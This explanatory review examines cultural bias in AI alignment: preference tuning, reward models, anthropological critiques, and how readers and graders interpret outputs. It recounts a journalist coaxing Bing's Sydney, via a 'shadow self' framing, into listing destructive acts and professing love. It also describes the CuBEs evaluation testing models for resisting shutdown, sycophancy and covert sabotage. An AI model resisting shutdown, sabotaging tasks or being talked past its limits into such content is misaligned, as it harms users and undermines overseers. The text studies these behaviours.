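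All PRISM participants spoke English and took part through one online platform, and the sample leaned white, Western and educated. The models also differed in the length and layout of their answers and in how readily they refused, so participants could prefer one for reasons unrelated to values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) analysed the written comments from PRISM's conversations about values and controversies. Only 11.4% of the comments gave agreement with the participant's values as a reason for preferring an answer, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. The share citing values was about 10% even when two answers expressed very different values. A reward model trained on such choices learns a mixture of taste, usefulness and conviction, so a developer cannot infer a culture's values directly from it.

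### Models before and after tuning

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared nine open models at successive stages of training. In one test, a model had to name the secret word from the transcript of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. Accuracy differed between the dialects by about one percentage point before tuning and by as much as 17.1 points afterwards. It rose for all three dialects, but most for American English. For one model, the gains were 29.3 points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian and 15.2 on Indian.

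Most of that gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned from example answers. The later preference step added little, so the choice of examples deserves as much scrutiny as the choice of annotators. Three of the four finished chatbots learned from comparisons made by GPT-4 rather than by people, and GPT-4 passes on whatever preferences OpenAI's own tuning gave it.

Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model used to tune Starling, one of the chatbots. They had it score 181 countries as answers to 554 opinion questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking closely matched Americans' opinions of foreign countries in Gallup polls (a rank correlation of 0.93 with the 2017 poll and 0.85 with the 2023 poll). Starling itself did not show the same ranking. Its answers about countries resembled those of the untuned model it was built from, probably because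 few tuning prompts concerned countries, so the reward model's bias had little opportunity to affect them.

### Reward models bring their own preferences

Developers make a reward model by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result keeps some of that model's value biases. The researchers had ten leading reward models, built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score every word in the vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and autonomy higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships. The difference appeared even when one developer had trained a model of each kind on identical comparisons, with the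 Llama-based model ranking "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based model ranking "Love" highest.

To test whether annotators' choices would remove this difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models on the same data. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. About 100,000 comparisons brought Llama and Gemma close together, but did not close the gap between either of them and the Chinese model Qwen. The corpus can therefore influence the chatbot through both the starting model and the reward model that is supposed to correct it. Two American companies made Llama and Gemma, and the study doesn't trace the preference for "Freedom" or "Love" to a particular society, so these results don't establish a contrast between individualist and collectivist cultures.

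Other tests measure cultural knowledge. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave reward models 8,576 prompts from ten cultures, each with one suitable answer and three unsuitable ones. The best model, a version of Qwen, picked the suitable answer 76.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Questions about values were the hardest. The researchers then edited some answers. One version changed the custom itself, and others only rephrased the answer, translated it or removed the culture's name. The best models' scores shifted most when the custom changed. Weaker models reacted more to the wording, so a chatbot tuned on them could earn reward for mentioning Japan even if it described Japanese customs incorrectly.

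This test wrongly treats each language as a single culture, with one entry for Spanish and one for Arabic. Its questions on values come from an opinion survey, but it allows only one right answer per culture, which makes a divided public look unanimous. A reward model could do well on it by learning each country's majority view, which is the first half of the mechanism that erased answer B.

### The answers nobody offered

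Annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown, which a language model usually writes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, the annotators' choices can't reveal this difference, even if the developer hires many religious annotators.

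Their team at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between model-generated replies curated to lean traditional or secular, or to stress security or self-expression. Within every country, people's preferences varied widely on both scales. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, almost all the models' answers were secular and self-expressive, a range that matched 41% of the participants' scores. When a model wrote four answers to one prompt, usually none was traditional.

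As a simple remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They then tried to train models towards each of the four values. Models fine-tuned on ordinary candidate answers barely changed, while those fine-tuned on the varied answers beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a tuning method can learn from a set of candidates, not whether people would like the outcome. Meta has since used the technique to collect 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries, and has published them. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

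### Written principles

Developers can also write down what they want. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced, a language model compares answers using written principles, and its judgements replace many of those made by annotators. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a counterpart, the Model Spec. Anyone can read such a document, object to a sentence in it and check the chatbot against it, which nobody can do with 33,000 rankings. But employees of two American companies write these documents. And when a principle uses a word like "harmful" or "respectful", the model applies the sense of the word that it learned from its corpus and earlier tuning.

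Anthropic and OpenAI have both experimented with public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from different countries how its models should behave, and revised some parts of its Model Spec that respondents disagreed with. In both cases company staff decided how to turn the responses into rules.

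People may agree on principles more readily than on cases. When Kirk and colleagues asked each PRISM participant to write instructions for an AI model in their own words, the same ideas recurred, including factual accuracy, professionalism and avoiding harm. In their ratings, participants also agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers matter, but they disagreed widely about whether a model should share their values.

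Yao and colleagues tested how well people's general values predict their judgements in particular cases. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, then answered questions about concrete situations and ranked the values behind their answers. The questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values a person would rank higher only 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. People ranked self-direction far above conformity in questions about personal life choices, but put conformity first in questions about law and justice. A language model translated between the two sets of values, and its mistakes may account for part of the mismatch. Even so, a principle such as "respect the user's autonomy" probably leaves most of the cultural decisions to the person or model applying it.

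### More than one target

Some critics reject optimising values at all. Researchers who accept it but want to serve people who disagree with one another call their programme pluralistic alignment. The most direct proposal is to fit a separate reward model for each group. If the 30 annotators who chose B all belong to one community, its members get a chatbot that tells them to offer again. But the hundred annotators might instead come from two countries, fifty from each, with 35 in each country choosing A. Each country's reward model would then be fitted to the same 70–30 split, and at β = 0.2 both chatbots would give A 98.6% of the time.

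The choice of groups therefore decides who benefits, and people disagree about what the groups are. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,629 people in 13 countries which parts of their identity matter most to their culture. Across all countries, 48% named religion or tradition and 36% named nationality. In Nigeria, 70% named ethnicity or tribe and only 27% named nationality, so a "Nigerian" reward model would merge the groups that many Nigerians care about most. Yao and colleagues also found that, in the four Asian samples, the values of age groups, regions and other subgroups within a culture differed almost as much as those of the cultures themselves.

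Other proposals change how a developer combines the groups' preferences. MaxMin-RLHF trains for whichever group the model serves worst, which protects a small minority but can give a few people as much influence as everyone else together. A developer can also have the chatbot present several reasonable views. This suits a question about euthanasia better than a request for a dinner plan, and someone must still decide which views are reasonable.

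Personalisation learns from each user instead of from a group. It needs a lot of data about each person, and it can mistake what someone likes for what a situation requires. Yao and colleagues raise the second objection, arguing that behaviour among other people also depends on relationships and shared expectations. An Iranian student who prefers to be asked three times may be cooking for an American roommate, and a chatbot that has learned only her preferences will tell her to keep offering food after the roommate declines.

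## The argument that AI rests on one culture's picture of people

Preference tuning assumes that a developer can learn what people value from their choices, turn it into a score and train a model to raise that score. Sonja Schmer-Galunder, of the University of Florida's engineering college, thinks the problem starts with this assumption, before anyone hires an annotator. In *Anthropology for AI*, Schmer-Galunder (2025) argued that AI developers have mistaken one culture's idea of human beings, as "rational, bounded, utility-maximizing individuals", for human nature. "Bounded" here means complete without other people.

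Her longer 2026 paper, *Culture in the Code*, is theoretical, with no experiments, and applies seven anthropological concepts to AI. Most of the argument rests on three of them: thick description, relational personhood and monoculture. The other four have smaller roles. An origin story explains how things began and, through that, who has authority. Trobriand Islanders, for example, base land claims on the spot where their ancestors came out of the ground. Schmer-Galunder thinks stories of visionary founders work similarly in Silicon Valley. Structuralism holds that all human thought shares hidden categories, and she sees this idea in software built to read six universal emotions from faces. Liminality is the in-between stage of a rite of passage, and she thinks society is at such a stage in its relations with AI. A cargo cult copies the outward form of something without what makes it work.

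### Reading a Balinese bet

Her main example of thick description is the cockfight that Geertz studied in a Balinese village of about 500 people in 1958. Geertz (1972) explains in *Deep play* that the two owners and their allies put up equal central bets, while spectators bet among themselves at varying odds. In the 57 matches for which he had exact figures, the central bet averaged 85 ringgits and went as high as 500, at a time when a labourer earned about 3 a day.

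The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "deep play" to mean gambling for stakes so high that it is irrational. If a man with £1,000 bets £500 on an even chance, the £500 he could lose matters more to him than the £500 he could win. Geertz explained that the Balinese who gambled this way on cockfights were staking status. A man almost never bet against a cock from his own kin group, and he backed his village's bird against an outsider's, whatever he thought of its chances. A program that learned only from his bets would infer that he expected his cousin's cock to win, or that he enjoyed risk.

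Schmer-Galunder gets one detail wrong in her retelling when she describes owners betting at even odds on visibly mismatched birds. Geertz found that the larger the bet, the more carefully owners matched the birds, even setting the stronger one's spur at a worse angle. Favourites won 7 of 14 matches when the central bet exceeded 100 ringgits, and 19 of 29 when it was under 40. Geertz needed these counts to support his interpretation, and *Deeper Play*, a 2015 reassessment, finds very little description of particular events after the first few pages of Geertz's essay. It is a useful corrective for anyone who thinks thick description does without numbers and generalisation.

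Geertz also conceded in a footnote that Bentham's "utility" need not mean money. A utility function that included status and loyalty could explain the bets. The cockfight therefore shows that an observer can badly misread a choice, though a formula might still represent what the bettor wants.

### Persons and gifts

Relational personhood is the idea that people become persons through their ties to others. Schmer-Galunder takes it partly from Marcel Mauss, whose 1925 study of gift exchange found that giving, receiving and returning gifts create kinship, status and obligation in very different societies. She finds a related view in Ubuntu, an African philosophy that ties rights and responsibilities to the community rather than to separate individuals. She complains that software keeps a person's name as a unique identifier but drops its connection to ancestors and descendants.

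The objection fits preference tuning fairly well. An Iranian host's second offer of food is a small gift, and its meaning depends on her relationship with the guest. An annotator comparing two answers usually knows nothing about the host or the guest. But a developer could include the relationship in the question, for example by asking for the best advice to a host whose guest is her husband's employer. Individual judgements would still be useful, and Schmer-Galunder accepts that people have individual traits and autonomy. The contrast between relational and individualist societies should also be drawn cautiously, because Yao and colleagues' Asian participants ranked self-direction highly in their own lives.

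### Can choices reveal values?

Schmer-Galunder attributes three assumptions to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. One is that a developer can infer values from behaviour and quantify them. She replies that doing so distorts them in three ways:

- Categorical distortion puts different kinds of good on one scale. A family's ancestral land carries memories and obligations, so a plot of equal price elsewhere cannot replace it.
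- Relational distortion reads an act without the relationships that give it meaning, as with the Balinese bets.
- Temporal distortion freezes something that develops. A gift returned at once becomes a payment, so the delay is part of what makes it a gift. Old data also record what people expressed under conditions that may have disappeared.

Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour have partial answers, many of them collected by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. The usual model of choice, called Boltzmann rationality, already allows for mistakes:

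P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × E[*U*(*c*)])

The probability of choosing option *c* rises with its expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. (It is unrelated to the β in preference tuning.) At β = 0 the person chooses at random. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model again.

Loyalty to a cousin's bird pushes every bet the same way, so random error can't explain it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to model people as making sensible use of limited time, memory and attention, which explains many systematic mistakes. They also cite a result that supports Schmer-Galunder's argument. The same behaviour fits both a person pursuing one set of preferences and a person perversely working against the opposite set, and favouring the simpler explanation doesn't settle which is right. A developer therefore has to assume something about how people choose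 in order to infer values from their choices, and that assumption may well be cultural.

Decision theorists can avoid the single scale by scoring each value separately. Suppose staying on the ancestral land scores 9 for family ties and 3 for income, while moving to the city scores 2 and 8. Neither option is better on both values, so the model leaves them unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. A small pay rise in the city would break a tie but may not close a preferential gap. This approach answers much of the categorical objection, but the model still puts a number on each value, and a system that has to act must still find a way to choose between the options.

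Timing is easier to formalise. A reward that scores each moment separately cannot easily express keeping a promise, but a developer could use a formal language for sequences of events to write "return the gift, though not immediately". The rule would not specify when a delay becomes an insult. The two sides mostly agree on the larger point that values develop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct preferences from their reasons as they decide. They propose a model in which a person evaluates the options under several concepts, weighs those concepts against one another where she can, and then decides.

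### What cannot be added up

The next assumption is that the resulting numbers capture what matters. Schmer-Galunder cites Norman Campbell, who held that real measurement requires things that can be added together, as lengths can when rods are laid end to end. Profit and population meet this requirement, but beauty, justice and love do not. She gives the example of a tree, whose price as timber is a sensible measure for a timber merchant but leaves out the air the tree filters, the animals that live in it and what it means to the people nearby.

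Decision theorists can reasonably reply that utility isn't an amount of anything. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways, numbers can represent them. Suppose a woman prefers a friend's wedding to a concert, and a concert to staying at home. She is also indifferent between the concert for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the wedding and a 30% chance of staying at home. If the wedding counts as 1 and home as 0, the concert's utility is 0.7, which we can work out from her preferences without adding amounts of friendship and music.

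The proof does require that she can rank every pair of options, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people could not. They also give a better version of Schmer-Galunder's complaint. They argue that "preference" is a thin concept because it records that one option is better without recording why. Helpfulness and honesty are examples of what philosophers call thick concepts, which describe and judge at once. A reward model may learn that annotators favoured accepting a guest's refusal. If it hasn't also learned whether they cared about the guest's comfort or about wasted food, it has little basis for advice on a case that nobody rated.

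### When a value becomes a target

Schmer-Galunder considers the most consequential assumption to be that a value is fit to be optimised once it is defined precisely enough. She traces this assumption to control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems such as missiles. She does not object to optimising delivery routes or error rates, but she expects Goodhart's law to apply to human values: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

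The law follows partly from selection. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then only 2 points better on average, and error accounts for the rest. Choosing high-scoring answers still improves quality here, but only by half the gain in score. The outcome is worse when something that raises the score also lowers quality, such as flattery that pleases annotators but misleads users. Developers limit the damage with the penalty for moving far from the starting model.

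Schmer-Galunder's second reason comes from Aristotle, for whom courage is the right response to danger, not the greatest possible risk-taking. She argues that optimisation overshoots this proper measure. But she confuses maximising a reward with maximising the behaviour it scores. If three offers of food are right in Tehran, a developer can set the reward at −(*n* − 3)², where *n* is the number of offers. This is highest at three, and the formula for Ohio can peak at one. The hard part is knowing where the peak should be in each situation, which the mathematics can't determine.

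She also worries that optimising for a good life settles what a good life is while people are still arguing about it, and she points out that a friendship pursued for its usefulness is no longer a friendship. The point about friendship concerns a person's motives, so a chatbot trained to give better advice about friends need not make its users calculating. The worry does seem apt for a chatbot trained to keep lonely people talking.

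Some alignment researchers would agree with much of Schmer-Galunder's argument. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would confine reward learning to narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. For other tasks, they would hold each system to standards suited to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. They list critics of preference-based alignment going back to 2018, so Schmer-Galunder exaggerates when she writes that alignment debates rarely examine these assumptions. Her claim is better supported for alignment practice, which they say does not yet reflect the criticism.

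### The forest and model collapse

Schmer-Galunder takes her account of German forestry from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. Eighteenth-century foresters planted timber trees in rows, which raised yields, and the method became a world standard for about a century. But they had also cleared the undergrowth, so the soil lost its leaf litter, and pests and storms did more damage. Later foresters had to add fertiliser and bring back birds and insects. Schmer-Galunder concludes that optimising a complex system for a narrow measure destroys the conditions that sustain it.

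*Anthropology for AI* calls the result *Waldsterben*, but EGO's *Waldsterben (Forest Dieback) in the 1980s* applies the word to a later disaster, which people at the time blamed on air pollution and acid rain. Foresters were also arguing about single-species planting by the 1880s. In the early twentieth century, the Swedish forestry scientist Henrik Hesselman recommended mixed forests because he wanted higher yields and thought mixed leaves improved the soil. He was optimising too, but with a better understanding of how forests grow. This suggests that the planters' mistake was to use a poor model and plan over too short a period, a mistake that a developer could also make or avoid. Scott himself accepts that nearly all analysis requires some abstraction.

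Model collapse, which the writer Jathan Sadowski nicknamed "Habsburg AI" after the inbred dynasty, can be explained without comparing models to forests. Suppose one in a hundred pages about dinner mentions a particular custom, and a new model learns from 100 such pages written by an older model. The chance that none of them mentions the custom is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, no later model can recover the custom from that text. With 1,000 pages the chance falls below one in 20,000, so in a large corpus only very rare customs are at risk of being lost by chance. Forest soil has no obvious counterpart in this process, so what happened to the forests is not evidence about models.

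### Whose picture of people is it?

Many of Schmer-Galunder's arguments against optimisation are themselves Western, which makes it harder to criticise optimisation as Western. She takes the idea of proper measure from Aristotle and that of incommensurable goods from the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum. The Balinese also calculated when they bet on cockfights. They haggled over odds, handicapped the stronger bird and lured gambling addicts into bad bets. Her real target is a narrower tradition in economics and decision theory that engineers inherited. Its tendency to treat manners or grief as optimisation problems may be culturally particular, but showing this would require comparing engineers trained in different places, which she doesn't attempt.

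Her description of AI also fits some stages of training better than others. Reward modelling assumes that one scale can represent people's choices, and it usually treats disagreement as noise around a single score. Pretraining doesn't assume that people choose rationally, since it only trains a model to predict text, including novels and family quarrels in which people act against their own interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models may learn roughly what words such as "helpful" mean by predicting text, though they doubt that these systems are good models of people.

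### Cargo cults and the colonial past

Schmer-Galunder applies the term "cargo cult" to chatbots that produce loving words with nobody behind them, and to users who treat those chatbots as people. By her account, Melanesian islanders built bamboo control towers and carved wooden headphones after the Second World War in the hope that American supply planes would return. *Anthropology for AI* acknowledges that anthropologists have criticised the colonial habit of calling such movements irrational, and responds that the islanders reasoned logically from what they had seen. The 2026 paper repeats the point about the islanders' reasoning but omits the criticism.

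I doesn't follow that the metaphor is harmless, because it works only if the islanders were wrong about the planes.

She reports what the islanders built but nothing they said about it, which makes this a thin description. The point about chatbots doesn't need the term, since "the form without the substance" conveys it without using the islanders as a byword for error.

The example bears on a wider objection, which Schmer-Galunder raises herself, that a discipline with anthropology's past is badly placed to correct anyone. She writes that anthropologists developed their most influential concepts largely in the service of colonial administration, classifying peoples and imposing outside categories on them. She answers that they have since spent most of a century reckoning with those failures, whereas AI developers are about where anthropologists were in 1920, confident in their methods and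 largely unaware of the effects. That is a fair reason to learn from anthropologists' mistakes, but it doesn't entitle them to speak for other people, and she wants affected communities to have more authority over interpretation. Still, she gives the Araweté of the Amazon and the Haudenosaunee of North America barely a sentence or two each, as if each people had a single outlook, the habit Abu-Lughod criticised.

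### Thick alignment

Schmer-Galunder calls her alternative "thick alignment", a phrase she takes from Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, who presented the idea in an Oxford lecture in October 2023. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson* describes thin alignment as the technical work of encoding values in AI, which is important but too narrow. Thick alignment also examines how people use a system, what it means to those involved, who profits from it and who holds power over whom. Nelson adds that this analysis helps form human values as well as reflecting them, so she wants the people affected to take part.

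Nelson and Green (2026), in *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance*, discuss companion chatbots, which developers had presumably tested to some minimum standard. People then turned to them for therapy and company, and some came to serious harm. Nelson thinks developers could have anticipated such uses and discussed them before release. She cites as a precedent the ethics programme that accompanied the Human Genome Project. The programme did not stop a Chinese researcher from editing human genes, but after years of discussion the international community could say almost immediately that this was wrong.

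Nelson had tried public participation in government, when her White House team drafted the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Every member kept two hours free each Tuesday to talk with anyone who asked, including rabbis and high school students. These meetings were consultation rather than ethnography, and they reached people who already cared enough to book one. Her proposal allows optimisation, as long as a broad discussion comes first and continues. Schmer-Galunder's version is more radical because she holds that some values should never become targets, so a developer could accept Nelson's proposal and still reject Schmer-Galunder's.

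### What a developer could change

Schmer-Galunder calls her conclusion "not a roadmap but a reorientation", so developers who accept it would have to devise their own procedure. They could begin by collecting reasons and circumstances along with annotators' choices. For the dinner question, they would record where the meal takes place, how well the host and guest know each other, and why the annotator prefers one answer. They could also score the guest's comfort and the host's courtesy separately. When the two conflict and the user hasn't said where the meal is, the chatbot would ask before giving advice.

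Much of this information is verbal, so it was once hard to use at scale. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) argues that language models can now represent cultural context in words, whereas earlier systems had to reduce it to numbers. A developer could therefore train a reward model on written descriptions of situations as well as on rankings. If a language model summarises those descriptions, its own defaults may affect the summaries, so the people described should check them.

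Developers could also decide never to train on certain quantities, such as how long a lonely user keeps talking. They could interview users to see what tuning has done, and keep the results out of training. That protection weakens if they repeatedly release whichever version does best in the interviews, because they are then optimizing for the interview results too.

A developer could test fairly cheaply whether the extra description is worth collecting. It could tune two copies of a model on the same comparisons, including the reasons and circumstances for only one copy, and ask hosts and guests in Tehran and Ohio to judge each copy's advice on new situations. If they saw no difference, the developer would have little reason to pay for thick description at this stage of training.

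## How readers and automated graders interpret model outputs

People and programs apply their own conventions when they read and judge a model's outputs. *Toward cultural interpretability* (Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, 2025) examines this through one famous conversation. It proposes combining linguistic anthropology, which studies how people's ways of speaking depend on their culture, with interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a model produces the outputs it does.

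### The Sydney conversation

In February 2023 the *New York Times* published a long conversation between its journalist Kevin Roose and the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which Microsoft's staff called Sydney. Roose asked Sydney how it felt about its rules, then about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that a person hides. When Sydney declined to go on, Roose called himself a friend and said that exploring dark urges was healthy. Sydney then listed destructive acts such as spreading misinformation, making a virus and stealing nuclear codes. The software twice deleted such a list just after it appeared. When Roose pressed for more, Sydney called him manipulative and asked him to leave it alone, and he apologised.

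The conversation stayed calm until Roose returned to the subject and the software deleted another answer. Sydney then asked, "Can I tell you a secret?", and said it loved him. Roose tried to change the subject, accused the chatbot of manipulating him and eventually gave up.

He later wrote that the declaration came "out of nowhere". Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, didn't know the reason either, but said that teasing a model down a "hallucinatory path" takes it further from reality. Other chatbot users look for somebody behind the words. The anthropologist Courtney Handman compares them to worshippers trying to identify the god that possesses a speaker, in an article whose abstract appears in the notice *LLMs and Ling Anth Reading Group* (Language Machines, 2025). She thinks chatbots' flaws encourage the search, because fluent but partly incoherent talk gives some users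 a sense of hidden depth.

### Manners, quarrels and love talk

Jones and colleagues use Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory to examine what each turn in the conversation called for, rather than what Sydney or Roose may have felt. In this theory, a "preferred" reply is the one that convention favours, whatever the speaker wants. The preferred reply to a question is an answer, and someone who won't answer should soften the refusal with an apology or a reason. When Roose asked for the chatbot's internal code name, Sydney apologised, refused and explained that the name was confidential.

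By this standard Roose was the ruder of the two. Sydney asked what he thought about being human and about his own shadow self, and he replied with another question about Sydney. The quarrel over the deleted lists also follows a convention. Speakers often correct what they have said, which conversation analysts call repair, and a listener who rejects a repair tends to start an argument. Roose rejected Sydney's repair, and Sydney replied angrily when an English speaker would expect it.

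"Can I tell you a secret?" is a standard way to get a listener's agreement before changing the topic. Roose had been asking for secrets and professing friendship from the start, so a confession of love provided both a secret and intimacy. The preferred reply to such a confession is "I love you too", which he didn't give.

Jones and colleagues pay particular attention to repetition. When Roose called the situation "pretty weird", Sydney repeated his sentence but substituted "pretty normal". When he accused it of "love-bombing", it answered with "love-learning", then coined "love-teach" and "love-grow". Lovers echo each other's phrasing to show attention, and people who are quarrelling do it to contradict each other. Earlier, Roose had said vulnerability was the key to forming relationships. Sydney changed "relationships" to "trust" and accused him of breaking it.

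Jones and colleagues conclude that the model had learned much of what the anthropologist Dell Hymes called communicative competence, the ability to speak in ways that suit a culture and a situation. Some journalists had already offered a similar explanation. Ezra Klein, for example, suggested that the model had used the many stories people have written about sinister machines to predict that Roose wanted an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*.

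### The limits of a single transcript

The analysis gives good reason to doubt that Sydney's declaration came out of nowhere, or that only a hidden wish could explain it. But it doesn't show that the model was following a convention. Jones and colleagues concede that, without access to the model's internal workings, such readings "remain conjectural".

*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) offers a more mundane explanation. It attributes the persona to a long, strange system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), and probably also to imperfect tuning and a badly chosen sampling method, the rule by which software picks each token from the model's probabilities. The prompt forbade Sydney to reveal its name, which explains why it refused but not why it apologized. Some sampling methods make models repeat themselves, and Sydney was echoing Roose stiffly long before it mentioned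 love, so part of what looks like a lover's style may be a technical fault. Researchers could test this by replaying the conversation up to "pretty weird" many times under several sampling methods and counting the echoes.

Nobody outside Microsoft can run that check on the original system, which the company changed within weeks. Later models are poor substitutes because their training data includes texts by and about Sydney, so they can imitate it. A single transcript can't show how often Sydney behaved like this, and people shared this one because it was strange. It also can't show which conventions are specifically American. Brown and Levinson argue in *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage* that some politeness strategies occur across cultures, so a softened refusal might look equally polite in Lagos or Seoul.

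### Three lines of research

Comparing languages and speakers could answer that last doubt, and Jones and colleagues suggest three themes for such comparisons. The first, relativity, is that languages and cultures differ in what they require of a speaker. Turkish, for example, has a grammatical form that marks whether the speaker witnessed an event or only heard about it. A researcher could ask a chatbot to retell a rumour in Turkish and have native speakers check whether the reply presents it as something witnessed. The chat window also imposes a custom by making people take turns, whereas speakers of Kaluli in Papua New Guinea prefer talk that overlaps.

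Variation means the many competent ways of speaking one language, such as dialects and formal or casual styles. The obvious test is to make the same request in several styles and compare the answers. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), for example, varies how politely users address several models in three languages and measures the quality of the replies. It is harder to decide whether a chatbot should reply in the user's dialect, because the imitation can seem welcoming or reinforce a stereotype.

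Indexicality is the way a choice of words points to a relationship or an identity. A French speaker who switches from *vous* to *tu* is treating the listener as a friend. A tester could make that switch halfway through a conversation with a chatbot, then ask French readers whether its next reply seems warm, cold or presumptuous.

Few linguistic anthropologists took up such questions until recently. In *Language machines*, Lamoureaux, Castelle and Weichselbraun (2026) introduce a special issue of the *Journal of Linguistic Anthropology* on language models, which includes Handman's article. They say their field had sidelined language technologies, partly because of disciplinary boundaries and partly because of its own beliefs about what language is. They want colleagues to study how people talk with the models and which ideas about language the models carry. The *Journal of the Royal Anthropological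 Institute* also published a group of articles on the subject that spring, which Nakassis (2026) announced in *JRAI thematic cluster*.

### Looking for conventions inside models

Interpretability researchers have begun to look for how models represent culture, but they mostly look for knowledge about countries. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the parts of a network that respond to a culture from those that respond to its language. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) adjusts internal features to change which culture a model assumes, and describes research that combines interpretability with the study of culture as "nascent".

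*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (Braun, 2026) comes closest to addressing conversational conventions. Braun trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, on a small Japanese model. One probe identified with 96% accuracy which of two situations a prompt described, where the two called for different levels of respectful language. Changing the situation changed the model's preferred wording in 93% of 56 items. The paper also reports that the model preferred the correct wording in only 55% of cases in one kind of situation and 34% in the other, which is hard to reconcile with the 93%.

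Braun also looked for indirect refusal, as when a Japanese speaker declines by saying only *chotto* ("a little") and trailing off. The probe scored 95%, but the model's preference changed with the situation in only 43% of items. Braun concluded that the probe had picked up other differences between the prompts. The study therefore found no reliable trace of indirect refusal, the convention most like Sydney's softened refusal.

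*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. Naming the United States changed the models' internal state less than naming any other country, which suggests that an American setting is their default. The researchers also gave the models false customs, for instance that Indonesian hosts open a present as soon as a guest hands it over. The share of answers that matched the documented custom was 58% to 75% when only the country was named, but 16% to 43% when the false custom was added.

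The models still retained the correct information. On questions that Google's Gemma had answered correctly when given only the country, it resisted the false custom 18% of the time. This rose to 86% when the researchers blocked the rest of the network from accessing the false statement. Across all three models, attributing the false custom to a guidebook cut resistance to between 5% and 8%, while having the user express doubt about it raised resistance to between 43% and 91%. Further training largely fixed the problem, but Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained to resist may dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community.

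An automated grader is also a language model that works from stated rules. If a developer's instructions describe Indonesian manners wrongly, the grader may apply that description even though the underlying model has learned a more accurate one. Arif and colleagues didn't test this, but their results make it likely.

### CuBEs and its graders

Developers now use automated graders to look for much more serious behaviour than rudeness. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, adapted Bloom, a tool from Anthropic in which language models invent a scenario, play the user and score the resulting conversation from 1 (the behaviour is absent) to 10. They tested 13 models for six behaviours:

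- self-preservation, or resisting shutdown;
- delusional sycophancy, or reinforcing a user's fantastical beliefs;
- political bias;
- covert sabotage on a developer's instructions;
- favouring the model's own outputs when acting as a neutral judge;
- implicit stereotyping.

Each test had versions set in 12 countries and one with no country specified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, which concerned work, health or family, and Gemini 3 Flash played the user and did the grading. All conversations were in English. This method examines a model's behavior over several turns, whereas survey comparisons examine its stated opinions.

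The largest difference was in political bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.78 when the scenario named no country and 2.72 across the 12 countries. Scenarios that named no country tended to centre on the American divide between conservatives and progressives, while those that named one brought in religion or colonial history. Each country's average comes from only nine conversations. Of the 78 combinations of model and behaviour, 14 have a gap whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero, which is more than chance would produce, but most of the gaps could be noise.

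The scores also depend on the grader's understanding as well as the model's behaviour. Claude scored 1.2 on political bias in Egypt. It may have been neutral, or Gemini may have failed to identify what counts as taking sides in Egyptian politics. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to grade the same conversations with and without cultural information and ask Egyptians to score them too. Ayad and colleagues report no such comparison.

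The comparison between automated graders and people used short invented dialogues. Five annotators from each country labelled 31 dialogues apiece, for a total of 1,860 labels. Label A meant the AI showed the behaviour, B that it partly did, and C that it did not.

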